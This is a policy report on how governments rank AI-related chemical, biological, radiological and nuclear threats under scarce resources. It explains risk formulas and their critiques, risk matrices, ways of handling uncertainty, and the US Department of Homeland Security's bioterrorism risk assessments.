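# Ranking AI-related threats from weapons of mass destruction when government resources are limited

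## What governments have to rank, and what is scarce

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) can kill or injure very large numbers of people, or make a place unusable, in a single attack. In most official usage, the term covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which emergency planners call CBRN threats. Governments spend money, staff time and diplomatic effort on all four, but never have enough to do everything that specialists in each field ask for. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, governments have also had to judge how artificial intelligence (AI) changes each threat, and the effects differ from one to another.

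A United Nations commission on conventional arms drew up the list of weapons of mass destruction (WMD) in 1948. According to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), the commission named atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with characteristics "comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or of the other weapons named. That last clause left the list open, and governments still expand it. On 15 December 2025 President Trump signed the White House order *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), which classified illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, and its core precursor chemicals as WMD. He told the Department of Homeland Security to use intelligence on WMD and proliferation against fentanyl smugglers.

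Designating a threat as a weapon of mass destruction (WMD) changes how agencies use their staff as well as what the threat is called. Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?* (2025) points out that plots to use a radiological weapon are very rare, while fentanyl dealing is widespread. Agencies such as Homeland Security and the Federal Bureau of Investigation now handle both. The commentary warns that a trend of such designations could weaken controls on the four original weapon types.

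### The four kinds of weapon

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium of a grade that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Making it takes large plants, special equipment and a great deal of money, and only states have managed it. One weapon can destroy the centre of a city, and a war between states with large arsenals could kill many millions. Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, a set of briefings for the European Union and its member states, say the main barrier to a nuclear weapon is getting the material. The later steps are easier only by comparison. Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, stress that assembling and maintaining the weapon also takes experience that no software supplies.

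Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or toxins to cause harm. Many of these occur in nature or have legitimate medical uses, so obtaining the starting material is less of an obstacle. Filippa Lentzos, who wrote the part on biology in the European briefings, argues that analysts who consider only access to materials badly misjudge the threat. Living organisms are fragile, evolve, and behave unpredictably at every stage, so the main barrier is the skill of handling them, which takes long trial and error to acquire. If the work were as simple as many suppose, she argues, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded at it. The likely users are secret state programmes and, less often, small groups. The possible harm varies more than for any of the other three weapon types. A release might affect nobody outside one room, while a contagious disease could cross borders and reach the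 attacker's own country.

Few substances are both toxic enough and physically suited to serve as chemical weapons. Marc-Michael Blum, who wrote the chemical part of the same briefings, counts fewer than ten agents that states made and stockpiled in quantity during the cold war. The ingredients overlap with those used in ordinary industry, so governments rely on trade controls. Both states and armed groups have used chemical weapons. Blum expects states to prefer small-scale assassination and sabotage, which they can deny, to the warfare with thousands of tonnes of chemicals that cold-war planners envisaged. Chemical agents do not multiply, so the harm stays near the point of release, with deaths in the thousands at worst.

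A radiological weapon spreads radioactive substances without a nuclear explosion, according to the United Nations disarmament yearbook. Hospitals and industry use radioactive sources, so the material is far easier to get than fissile material, and officials worry mostly about small groups. Such a weapon would probably kill few people, but it could close a city district for years and frighten far more people than it hurt. Bajema and Zarka studied only the other three types, and the European briefings don't cover radiological weapons either.

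### General models and specialised tools

Treating AI as one thing causes much confusion, as Bajema (2024) warned diplomats in *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation*. A general language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, learns from enormous amounts of text and produces new text in answer to almost any request. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable available at the time. Specialised scientific tools learn from narrower, carefully prepared data and do one sort of job. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks.

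Bajema and Zarka observe that rich states can collect private data, hire teams and build their own tools, whereas small groups and poorer states will mostly use publicly available ones. A public language model is cheap and covers a wide range of subjects, but it makes mistakes that a beginner may not notice. They made this assessment in September 2025, and they call current models prototypes and expect any assessment to become outdated quickly.

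They divide AI into predictive AI, which finds patterns and makes forecasts, and generative AI, which produces new content. This division does not quite match the one between general and specialised AI. Blum describes a thought experiment by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-development company with a model for designing drug molecules of low toxicity. The company had the model look for highly toxic molecules instead, and it identified 40,000. The model was generative but also very specialised. Nobody made the molecules or tested their predicted toxicity in a laboratory, and Blum doubts that a small group would spend scarce resources on a new agent. The split between general and specialised AI is more useful for ranking threats, because it bears on who can get hold of a tool and how much they must already know to benefit from it.

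### Three routes from AI to harm

AI can help somebody make a weapon. Bajema and Zarka divide that work, the development pathway, into five stages:

1. Research and development, the scientific work on materials, devices and processes.
2. Acquisition of source materials, equipment and facilities.
3. Production, the step up from trial quantities to the amounts a weapon needs.
4. Weaponisation, which turns the material into something usable as a weapon.
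5. Delivery to the target.

An actor has to complete all five stages, so help with one matters only to the extent that the actor can complete the others. If AI halves design time but the actor still cannot obtain the material, the risk hardly changes. Much of what weapons makers know is also missing from AI training data, because it is secret or learned through practice. Bajema and Zarka see this gap narrowing where machines that follow digital instructions, such as 3D printers and automated laboratories, take over physical work.

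The second route is through nuclear early warning and command, and it doesn't require anyone to build or acquire a new weapon. Nuclear-armed states have long used automation in these systems, mostly software that follows fixed rules. They are now considering models that learn from data, which could sort sensor readings faster and give leaders a fuller picture. Alice Saltini, who wrote the nuclear part of the European briefings, lists four weaknesses of such models: they make confident errors, nobody can fully trace how they reach an output, they give hackers new openings, and their behaviour can depart from human values. Officers may also trust them too much or too little. How dangerous an error is depends on where in the system the model is used and whether a person or a second, independent system checks it. A false reading from an intelligence platform outside nuclear command can also be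 dangerous, because it may reach the people deciding whether an attack is under way. Most details of these systems are secret, and Saltini concedes that some speculation is unavoidable.

AI can also help plan an attack or spread disinformation around one. During an outbreak, false reports could turn people away from health officials' advice. In a nuclear crisis, a forged video could mislead one government about what another intends. This route applies to all the weapon types, and the experts whom Bajema and Zarka consulted put it among the nearest risks. Disinformation can magnify the effects of a very small attack, or do damage without any attack. It also requires different defences, since customs inspections can't stop it.

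### Ability, skill and intent

Uplift is how much more an actor can do with AI than without it. If a novice cook makes a decent soufflé with a chatbot's help but could have done nearly as well with a cookbook, the uplift is small. Bajema and Zarka use the term only for help to novices. The broader sense, which covers any actor, is more useful for ranking because a state's gain may matter as much as an amateur's.

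Raising the ceiling means that AI enables already skilled people to do what nobody could do before. For example, a chess grandmaster studying with a computer might find a strong opening move that no human had considered. A beginner with the same computer would not know what to do with the move.

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not convey. For example, someone can read a full account of how to ride a bicycle and still fall off. Bajema and Zarka regard the need for tacit knowledge as a central limit on what AI can contribute to weapons work, though they acknowledge that advances in robotics could weaken this limit.

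Intent is an actor's decision to seek or use a weapon, not the ability to do so. Bajema and Zarka complain that writers on AI and biology focus on ability and neglect intent. Violent groups usually have access to conventional weapons that are easier to get and control, and few have gone beyond an interest in biological ones. This is a good reason to discount alarming estimates, but if AI made ten times as many people capable of an attack, and the same share of them wished to carry one out, the number of dangerous people would still rise tenfold.

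### Who does the ranking

No single office ranks these threats. The work falls to several bodies, each with its own decision to make and its own shortage.

| Body | What it decides | What it is short of |
|---|---|---|
| National security councils | Which threats reach the head of government | Leaders' time, and analysts who understand both AI and weapons |
| Finance ministries | How much each department may spend | Money, and a common measure of harm prevented |
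| Defence departments | Which units, detectors and protective equipment to keep ready | Specialists whom other missions also want |
| Health departments | How much disease surveillance, medicine and hospital capacity to maintain | Steady funding between emergencies, and laboratory staff |
| Diplomats | Which talks to open and which proposals to press | Negotiating time, and the consent of other states |
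| Treaty secretariats | How to use inspectors and technical help within their mandate | Members' contributions, and legal authority |

A government can increase a budget quickly, but training a weapons specialist takes years, and money cannot oblige a reluctant government to sign a treaty. Bajema also found policymakers and diplomats unsure what AI is and what it can do, which makes it hard for them to tell a sound warning from a weak one. Research may take too long to help them. Blum thinks that a three-year project on AI and chemical weapons, with a year or two to put its results into practice, would be out of date before it finished.

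International institutions are also better equipped to use extra resources against chemical weapons than against biological ones. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, can use additional money or staff under existing rules. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention has no comparable body and no system of verification. Responsibility for compliance rests mainly with its member states, which numbered 186 when Lentzos wrote in January 2025. A government that wants to strengthen biological inspections must therefore first win an agreement that negotiators tried and failed to reach in the 1990s.

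### The central question

Recent writing on AI and WMD concentrates on biology. Bajema and Zarka accept that there are reasons for this. Biotechnology is advancing quickly in private hands, most of its tools are dual use (they have both peaceful and hostile uses), and the recent pandemic showed how much harm disease can do. But they ask whether this focus leaves equal nuclear and chemical risks unattended.

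Most of the difficulty lies in the word "equal". If analysts have neglected intent, they may well have overstated the biological danger, but it does not follow that the nuclear or chemical danger is as large. The risks also differ in kind. The biological worry is mainly that new people will gain a weapon, while the nuclear worry that Bajema and Zarka emphasise is that existing owners will make a mistake with theirs. To compare the two, a government has to estimate how likely each is and how much harm it would do. It also has to estimate the marginal return, which is the reduction in harm that the next unit of money or staff time would bring. Even for the largest threat, the case for a bigger budget is weak if nobody has a useful way to spend the extra money.

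Four trade-offs come up again and again in such decisions:

- A government can prepare for the attack it is most likely to see, which will probably be small, or for the catastrophe that may never come.
- It can spend on present dangers, such as standing nuclear arsenals, or on abilities that AI may give somebody in five years' time, when waiting for proof could mean acting too late.
- Treaties and deterrence work mainly on states, while police work and safeguards on public AI models do more against small groups.
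- Money that goes into preventing an attack is not available for responding to one, although some response measures, such as disease surveillance, are all-hazards measures that help against several threats at once, natural epidemics among them.

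## How a ranking can be calculated, and where the calculation fails

To rank these threats, a government has to put likelihood, harm and the effect of its spending on one scale. Security agencies commonly start from a formula:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

*Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) defines threat as the people or states that might cause harm, together with their intentions and abilities; vulnerability as the weaknesses in equipment, institutions or oversight that would let them succeed; and consequence as the resulting harm. To calculate risk, an analyst needs a number for each term. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes and criticizes the usual choice, which is the probability of an attempted attack, the probability that the attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful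 attack. If there is a 10% chance of an attempt this year, a 20% chance that it succeeds, and a success would kill 500 people, the risk is 0.1 × 0.2 × 500 = 10 deaths a year.

Because the terms are multiplied, halving any one of them halves the risk, so a government can work on whichever is easiest to change. FAS gives nuclear arms control as an example. Hotlines between capitals reduced vulnerability to misreading the other side, and treaties such as New START capped arsenals, which limited the possible consequences. FAS warns that AI may raise all three terms at once by making attackers more capable, making systems more opaque and leaving less time to respond. If each term rose by half, the risk would more than triple.

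### Expected loss and the next unit of money

The product of the three terms is the expected loss, the average loss over a very long run of similar years. Analysts often merge threat and vulnerability into one figure, the yearly probability that the harmful event happens. The example below does this, and all its numbers are invented.

| Threat (invented figures) | Probability in a year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year | Reduction that $100 million buys | Expected deaths averted a year |
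|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Nuclear escalation | 0.05% | 10,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.1% | 5 |
| Chemical attack | 5% | 200 | 10 | 30% | 3 |

The order is nuclear, biological, chemical by size of risk, but biological, nuclear, chemical by marginal return, which is shown in the last column. Nuclear escalation is five times as large a risk as a biological attack, but in this example the money barely reduces it, so spending $100 million on the biological threat averts four times as many expected deaths as spending it on the nuclear one. The chemical risk is 500 times smaller than the nuclear risk, yet their returns differ by less than a factor of two because a cheap measure removes nearly a third of the chemical risk.

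If the biological probability is ten times lower, at 0.01% a year, the expected loss falls to 100 deaths, the same 2% reduction averts 2, and the biological threat drops from first place to last. Smaller corrections also change the order. The biological threat falls behind nuclear escalation once its probability is below 0.025%, and behind chemical attack below 0.015%. The first of these changes requires an error of just over a factor of four, and few people who estimate the chance of something that has never happened would claim to be more accurate than that.

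The ranking also depends on the units used to measure harm and resources. A radiological weapon would rank very low if harm were counted only in deaths. To count the loss of a city district as well, a government has to decide how many deaths that loss is equivalent to, a value judgement it may prefer not to publish. A foreign ministry would divide the deaths averted by weeks of negotiating time instead of money, and a health ministry might divide them by laboratory staff, so each could rank the same risks differently.

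Returns usually diminish, because a sensible department buys its most effective measures first. Suppose that in each field, each additional $100 million averts half as many deaths as the $100 million before it. With the original probabilities, a government that puts $500 million into biology averts 20, then 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 expected deaths a year, or about 39 in total. If it puts $300 million into biology and $100 million into each of the other two fields, it averts 35 + 5 + 3 = 43. Putting everything into nuclear escalation, the largest risk, averts fewer than 10. The government averts the most deaths by moving money to the field where the next $100 million would avert the most, until it would avert about the same number in every field.

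The rule has an exception that matters for small budgets. Some measures achieve little until they are complete. For example, a laboratory with half its staff may be unable to run any tests. When returns rise before they fall, spreading money thinly can leave every programme with too little money to work, and funding a single priority may be better.

### Terms that depend on one another

Risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticized the formula before he and Gerald Brown of the Naval Postgraduate School took up the argument together. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008), Cox examined a framework that the US Department of Homeland Security was using to protect infrastructure, and then the formula in general. He objected that the formula does not adjust for correlations between its terms, that analysts cannot simply add up the risks it produces, that its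 scores do not show how best to divide a defensive budget, and that all three inputs are subjective and ambiguous.

A simple case shows why correlation matters. Suppose that guards at a site are alert on half of all days, when an attack has a 10% chance of success, and slack on the other half, when it has a 90% chance. Average vulnerability is 50%. Attackers who cannot tell the days apart will succeed about half the time, while those who watch the site and wait for a slack day will succeed 90% of the time. An analyst who multiplies averages gives both groups the same score. In a later exchange, Brown and Cox (2011) stress in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that such correlations can reverse the order of a ranking as well as make it less precise.

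Attackers may also respond to the ranking. Brown and Cox imagine experts who list five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns of the list chooses the middle one, because the defender will have prepared for the top two and the bottom two probably won't work. The top two then have no chance of happening. A different attacker, unsure what would succeed, might take the list as advice and attempt the first attack on it. The experts cannot know which attacker they face, so they cannot know whether their ranking is completely wrong or completely right.

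Even an accurate record of past attacks can produce the wrong ranking. In another of their invented cases, attackers have tried method A 1,100 times and succeeded in 46% of attempts, and have tried method B 1,011 times and succeeded in 11%. A defender who could guard against only one would choose A. But B is the easier method for both elite and ordinary attackers. Elite attackers succeeded in 50% of their attempts at A and in 10 of their 11 attempts at B, while ordinary attackers succeeded in 5% of their attempts at A and 10% at B. B has the lower overall success rate because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts at B, and elite attackers made nearly all the attempts at A. Stronger defences against A would push both groups towards B, where each succeeds about twice as often.

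Anyone who compares weapon types by their past failure rates risks the same mistake. If most groups that have tried biological weapons were unskilled, their failures are weak evidence of how skilled people, or unskilled people with much better help, would fare.

These objections apply more strongly to some threats than to others. Brown and Cox accept probabilistic risk assessment for engineered systems and natural hazards, which do not adapt to the defender's plans. A false alarm in a nuclear warning system resembles an engineering failure more than a terrorist plot, so the method is probably less misleading there, although rival states do adapt to each other's systems. A single table that covers accidental escalation and deliberate attack therefore combines figures of quite different reliability.

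Ezell, one of the researchers whose defence of the method had provoked the dispute, replied that toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work on real problems, and that intelligence analysts already take into account what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and that analysts cannot account for knowledge they do not have. They are right on both points, but their invented cases show only that the formula can mislead, not how often it does. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) still judged the three terms a suitable way to break risk into parts. FAS, which cites Cox's criticisms, treats the formula as a heuristic rather than a literal equation. The formula is useful as a checklist of what to ask about each weapon, but it is a poor way to calculate final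 scores.

### Colour-coded matrices

Many organisations avoid numbers and place each risk on a grid of likelihood against severity, with boxes coloured from green through amber to red. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) calculates that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases fewer than 10%. Very different risks land in the same box, and a smaller risk can be placed above a larger one. Where severe events are rare and mild events are common, a grid can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. Threats from weapons of mass destruction come close to that pattern, ranging from small chemical attacks to nuclear war.

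*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox and colleagues about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest rating for frequency. The one-ounce leak would be rated negligible in severity and therefore a medium risk, while the ten-pound leak would be rated a high risk. But the one-ounce leak releases over 52 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other.

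A grid does not rank the threats in the invented example above any better. If the lowest band of likelihood covers everything under 1% a year and the highest band of severity begins at 100,000 deaths, biological attack and nuclear escalation fall in the same box. The grid then hides both the fivefold difference in their size and the tenfold change in probability that moved biology from first place to last. It also leaves out what money can achieve against each threat. A grid may still help a committee notice a risk it had forgotten, but the committee cannot use it to decide how to divide a budget.

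### Averages that rest on rare events

In the example, the three expected losses add up to 6,010 deaths a year, and nuclear escalation accounts for 83% of them. Yet there would be no nuclear deaths in 1,999 years out of 2,000 and ten million in the remaining year, so no year would resemble the average. *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles* makes the same point about terrorism in Norway, where the expected number of deaths next year may be far from the actual number. Averages are more accurate across many countries or many years, but a finance minister budgets for one country and one year.

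Past averages can also understate a threat. An essay quoted in *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1* compares terrorism with home appliances, which kill about 200 people a year in the United States. It concludes that terrorism outside war zones does too little damage to justify large increases in spending. This is a fair challenge for conventional attacks, but the comparison fails for weapons of mass destruction because a single attack can kill so many people. One that killed a million people once in a century would add 10,000 deaths a year to the average, and none of those deaths would appear in the average until the attack happened.

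Waiting for evidence will not help much either. If the true probability of the biological attack in the example is 0.1% a year, there is a 95% chance that 50 years will pass without one. If it is 0.01%, the chance is 99.5%. Because these chances are so close, 50 years without an attack would hardly help to decide between 0.1%, which ranks the biological attack first, and 0.01%, which ranks it last.

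A ten-million-death event with a one-in-a-million yearly chance also has the same expected loss as the chemical attack in the table, 10 deaths a year. Many people would pay more to prevent the larger event, because a country can recover from 200 deaths and might not recover from ten million. That preference is reasonable, but the formula doesn't include it, so anyone who wants it in the ranking has to add an explicit weight for catastrophe.

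### When the probability is mostly a guess

Some critics would not use probabilities at all for the most extreme cases. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction through AI is so unlike anything in the past that numerical estimates are not justified enough to guide policy. This objection is weaker for chemical weapons, which people have used, than for catastrophes with no precedent. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that with the most advanced AI, nobody can even list all the events that might need a probability. It proposes constructing detailed disaster scenarios first, then having analysts assign losses and probabilities to them.

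*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) also works from scenarios. It traces a chain from a model with dangerous abilities to the release of a biological agent and then to mass injury. Unlike a score, such a chain shows where someone could intervene. But Chin classifies CBRN risk as intentional and linear, and works through only a biological case. The classification fits a person who misuses a model to make a weapon. It leaves out a false nuclear alarm, which can happen without anyone intending harm and in which small errors may amplify one another.

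Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance, and he recommends using more than one number. Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Judging only by those faces, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. You know that at least one of the six faces has a star, so your *belief* in a star, in the technical sense of the evidence in its favour, is 1/6. Two faces are blank, so at most four could have stars, and the *plausibility* of a star, meaning whatever the evidence has not ruled out, is 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility measures your ignorance.

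Lohn writes such a judgement as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. He applies this to a study in which a worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%, a difference of 250 times. The two groups could in principle have the same evidence in favour:

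| Group | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |

On these figures, the groups would disagree only about how strong the case against catastrophe is and how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups meant this. He complains that nobody had asked them. He wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

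The questions take little effort to ask and would help in comparing weapons. A low probability for a biological attack might rest on good evidence that the work is hard, or on almost no evidence at all, and a government should respond differently in each case. The arithmetic is less helpful. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If both are otherwise ignorant, their combined belief is 32%. If they assign the rest of their belief to no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. He admits that the rules can give strange results and that experts may be no better at estimating belief than probability. He also expects that high plausibility figures may prompt bolder policy. That is a danger for a ranking, because plausibility is highest where people know least, and a government that ranked threats by plausibility would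 favour whichever it had studied least.

### Choosing without a settled order

To account for attackers who respond to defences, Cox proposes a two-level model. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each way of dividing the budget, then picks the division that leads to the least damage. Brown and Cox use an invented case to show how much this can change the result. An attacker has the resources for only one of two plans, A, with a 30% chance of success, or B, with a 60% chance. If it succeeded, either would kill a million people. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, cutting deaths from a success to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting them to 200,000. Under a conventional analysis, the defender guards only against B, because it looks better for the attacker.

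But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. He uses B if it will, which has a 60% chance, and otherwise turns to A, which still has a 30% chance of working. Guarding only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000). Guarding lightly against both saves an expected 576,000, with 480,000 from the cases where he uses B and 96,000 from those where he falls back on A. If he cannot find out in advance, he always chooses B, and guarding only against B is better again. The right division of the budget therefore depends on what the attacker can find out, which the defender may not know.

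Models of this kind need a believable account of what attackers want. This is easier to give for a state with known rivals than for a small group whose aims may be religious, personal or confused. Getting an attacker's aims wrong can distort the ranking as badly as getting a probability wrong.

When the inputs are this uncertain, an analyst can carry a range through the calculation instead of a single figure. With a biological probability anywhere from 0.01% to 0.1%, the first $100 million spent on biology averts between 2 and 20 deaths a year. The figure for nuclear escalation is 5, which lies inside that range, so the honest result is that the order of the two is unknown. The government still has to spend the money. Robust choice means looking for an option that does tolerably well whichever figure turns out to be right. With $200 million to spend, and the same halving of returns as before,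 three of the options look like this:

| Use of $200 million (invented figures) | Deaths averted if the biological probability is 0.1% | Deaths averted if it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| All on biology | 30 | 3 |
| Half on biology, half on nuclear escalation | 25 | 7 |
| Half on nuclear escalation, half on chemical attack | 8 | 8 |

Splitting the money between biology and nuclear is never the best option, but it gives up at most a sixth of what the government could have achieved. Spending everything on biology gives up five-eighths if the lower probability is right. If both probabilities seem equally likely, biology alone averts an average of 16.5 deaths and the split averts 16, so protecting against the lower probability means averting only 0.5 fewer deaths on average.

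Another cautious rule, recommended by Brown and Cox, is to minimise the largest expected loss across all the probabilities that the defender can't exclude. In this example, that rule puts the whole budget into the biological threat instead of splitting it, because the rule depends only on the worst case, and total losses are highest when the biological probability is high. A government therefore has to decide what kind of robustness it wants before it asks an analyst for a robust budget.

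Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, strongly advocates this approach. His *Driving in the Dark* (2011) reviews decades of failed forecasts and argues that defence planners should assume their long-term predictions will be wrong. He recalls that in 1990 American planners foresaw neither the break-up of the Soviet Union nor the rapid rise of China. He also explains that rankings tend to look more certain than they are because an official who admits uncertainty weakens his department's claim on the budget.

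Danzig thinks planning for several scenarios is better than planning for one but won't prevent failure. He cites analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, who consider any small set of scenarios arbitrary and use software to generate hundreds, thousands or even millions. Planners can use scenarios to test a strategy but not to devise one. Danzig prefers strategies that rely less on foresight, and biological weapons are one of his examples. Detectors for an airborne attack look for a short list of known agents, but advances in biotechnology let attackers alter an agent or make a new one. He favours equipment and factories that can adapt once the threat is known, and so remain useful even if the ranking was wrong. Examples include vaccine production methods that don't require anyone to predict the disease.

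### Paying for information first

Research can be a better use of money than any defence, but only if its result could change what the government does. Brown and Cox assign zero value to information that cannot change a decision, however much it improves the forecast. In their example of the two attack plans, research that moved the estimate for B to either 40% or 80%, and the estimate for A to either 25% or 35%, would have no value because B would stay ahead in every case.

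The invented budget shows how to calculate the value of a study. Suppose the government has $100 million, and the biological probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%. Without further study, it should choose biology, which averts 11 expected deaths a year on average, against 5 for nuclear escalation. A perfect study would let it choose biology if the probability is 0.1%, averting 20, and nuclear escalation if it is 0.01%, averting 5, for an average of 12.5. The study is therefore worth 1.5 more expected deaths averted a year, or about $14 million at 11 deaths per $100 million. A real study is worth less because it might be wrong. A study that could only change the chemical threat's figure from 3 to between 1 and 4 would be worth nothing here, because the government would not choose chemical defence either way.

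If the $100 million would buy lasting protection, and the government holds it back for a year while the study runs, it gives up 11 expected averted deaths to gain 1.5 a year afterwards. It would take more than seven years to make up the loss, and by then the study's findings may be out of date. FAS advises policymakers to ask whether the evidence for or against a proposal is likely to arrive before the risk is locked in. Danzig recommends deciding faster in general but leaving the details most likely to change until late. In the example, the government could start spending on biology at once with money it can later redirect, and delay any purchase it could not undo if the study produced the lower figure.

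## Official risk assessments in the United States and Britain

The American and British governments have both tried to rank these threats. The United States built large probability models of terrorist attacks, starting with biological weapons, and then tried to combine them. Britain scores every kind of national emergency, from floods to terrorist attacks, on the same pair of five-point scales.

### How an event tree ranks biological agents

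Most of what outsiders know about the first American model comes from a critical review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had requested the review from the National Research Council, then the research arm of the National Academies. A 2004 presidential directive had ordered regular assessments of the biological threat to help with "rebalancing and refining investments" in biodefence. According to the council, DHS completed the first assessment in January 2006 and issued its report that October.

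DHS analysts considered 28 pathogens and toxins. They described an attack with each one as an event tree, a diagram that starts with a group's decision to attack and branches wherever events could go more than one way. Their tree had 17 steps, followed by an estimate of the harm. Experts supplied the probabilities at each branch, and computer models estimated how many people would fall ill or die. To rank the agents, the analysts multiplied together the probabilities along each path and the harm at its end, then added up the results for each agent.

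A much smaller tree, with invented numbers, works in the same way:

| Step (invented figures) | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| A group decides to attack this year | 2% | 2% |
| The group chooses this agent | 70% | 30% |
| It manages to obtain and produce the agent | 2% | 20% |
| Nobody stops the attack | 50% | 50% |
| Deaths if the attack succeeds | 10,000 | 500 |
| Expected deaths a year | 1.4 | 0.3 |

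An attack with Y is about four times as likely as one with X, but X ranks first because it would kill so many more people. A health department could use such a list to decide which vaccine to buy next.

DHS designed the model long before language models existed, but an event tree can easily include AI as a change in the probabilities at particular branches, not as a separate threat. If AI doubled a group's chance of obtaining and producing X, from 2% to 4%, the expected deaths from X would double to 2.8 a year. If AI helped only with choosing an agent, the effect would depend on which agent the group chose. An analyst would need to estimate AI's effect at each step separately, and in 2006 the experts were already struggling to estimate the probabilities without AI.

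### What the 2008 review objected to

The National Research Council found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results. It also found needlessly complicated probability models and far more detail than the data could support. At each branch, DHS had asked experts for a range of possible probabilities and how likely each was. The council recommended asking for a single probability instead.

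A harder problem was that the model assigned fixed probabilities to terrorists' choices, much like the chance that a valve fails in a power station. Suppose the government buys a treatment that cuts the deaths from a successful attack with X to 1,000. In the invented tree, 70% of groups still choose X, so expected deaths from the two agents fall from 1.7 a year to 0.44. But a group that heard about the treatment might well switch to Y. If every group did so, expected deaths would be 1.0 a year, and the treatment would have averted 0.7 deaths a year instead of 1.26. The council wanted DHS to model terrorists as intelligent opponents who watch the country's defences and pursue their own aims.

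DHS had also reported each agent's risk as a share of the total, and the council objected that this hid information decision-makers needed. In the example, X accounts for 82% of the risk and Y for 18%. Those shares would be the same if the total were 1,700 deaths a year instead of 1.7. An official can use the shares to choose between vaccines, but not to decide whether biodefence deserves more money than chemical defence.

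The council advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected these faults, and not to apply the method in its existing form to biological, chemical or radioactive threats. DHS (2008) had already written a technical response to a draft it received that January. When the final review came out in September, DHS promised that its later assessments, planned for every two years, would adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations", which left the department to judge which ones qualified.

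The mathematical errors were the easiest fault to correct. Modelling an intelligent opponent is much harder because, as in Cox's two-level model, the analyst has to know what the opponent wants. The council was still right to put risk management first, because a model that cannot predict how attackers will respond to a defence is a weak guide to which defence to buy, even if it ranks today's dangers correctly.

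### Extending the method to all four weapon types

DHS later assessed chemical weapons, and then radiological and nuclear ones. It also produced an integrated assessment of all CBRN threats, as a 2007 presidential directive required. This assessment is the closest either government has come to ranking the four weapon types directly. But its detailed results are classified, so nobody outside government can check the order or see how much it depends on the inputs the council criticised.

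At the request of Congress, the National Academies reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's risk analysis as a whole in 2010. The review committee thought the department's general approach was sound. But except for the work on natural disasters, it found none of the methods used by the department's offices yet adequate to support decisions, because nobody had tested whether the results were valid and reliable.

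The committee also advised against putting terrorism and natural disasters on one scale, because it expected the results to be inaccurate or misleading. This advice concerned the department's whole range of duties rather than the integrated CBRN assessment in particular. But some of the same difficulty arises within CBRN, because analysts can check their estimates for chemical attacks against real cases, while no nuclear terrorist attack has ever occurred.

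The National Academies recommended that DHS build its own expertise, use the three terms of the risk formula more carefully, and add social scientists who study how terrorists behave. They also wanted a stronger culture of risk analysis in the department, with better documentation and outside peer review.

Officials made limited use of the results. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2012 that DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 CBRN risk assessments. It found that the assessments had directly informed two of the 12 federal plans it identified for responding to CBRN attacks. That is a low number for work meant to guide the response to an attack, although an assessment may shape a decision without appearing in a plan.

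These assessments are most clearly linked to a budget through Project BioShield, a fund that Congress created in 2004 for medicines and vaccines against CBRN agents. The health department can buy a product through the fund only after DHS determines that the agent is a material threat to the country, so a DHS determination can lead to a large purchase. However, DHS bases each determination mainly on a separate study of the agent, and it had already made several determinations before it finished the first bioterrorism assessment. A high rank may have helped some agents get attention, but the ranking was not responsible for the whole fund.

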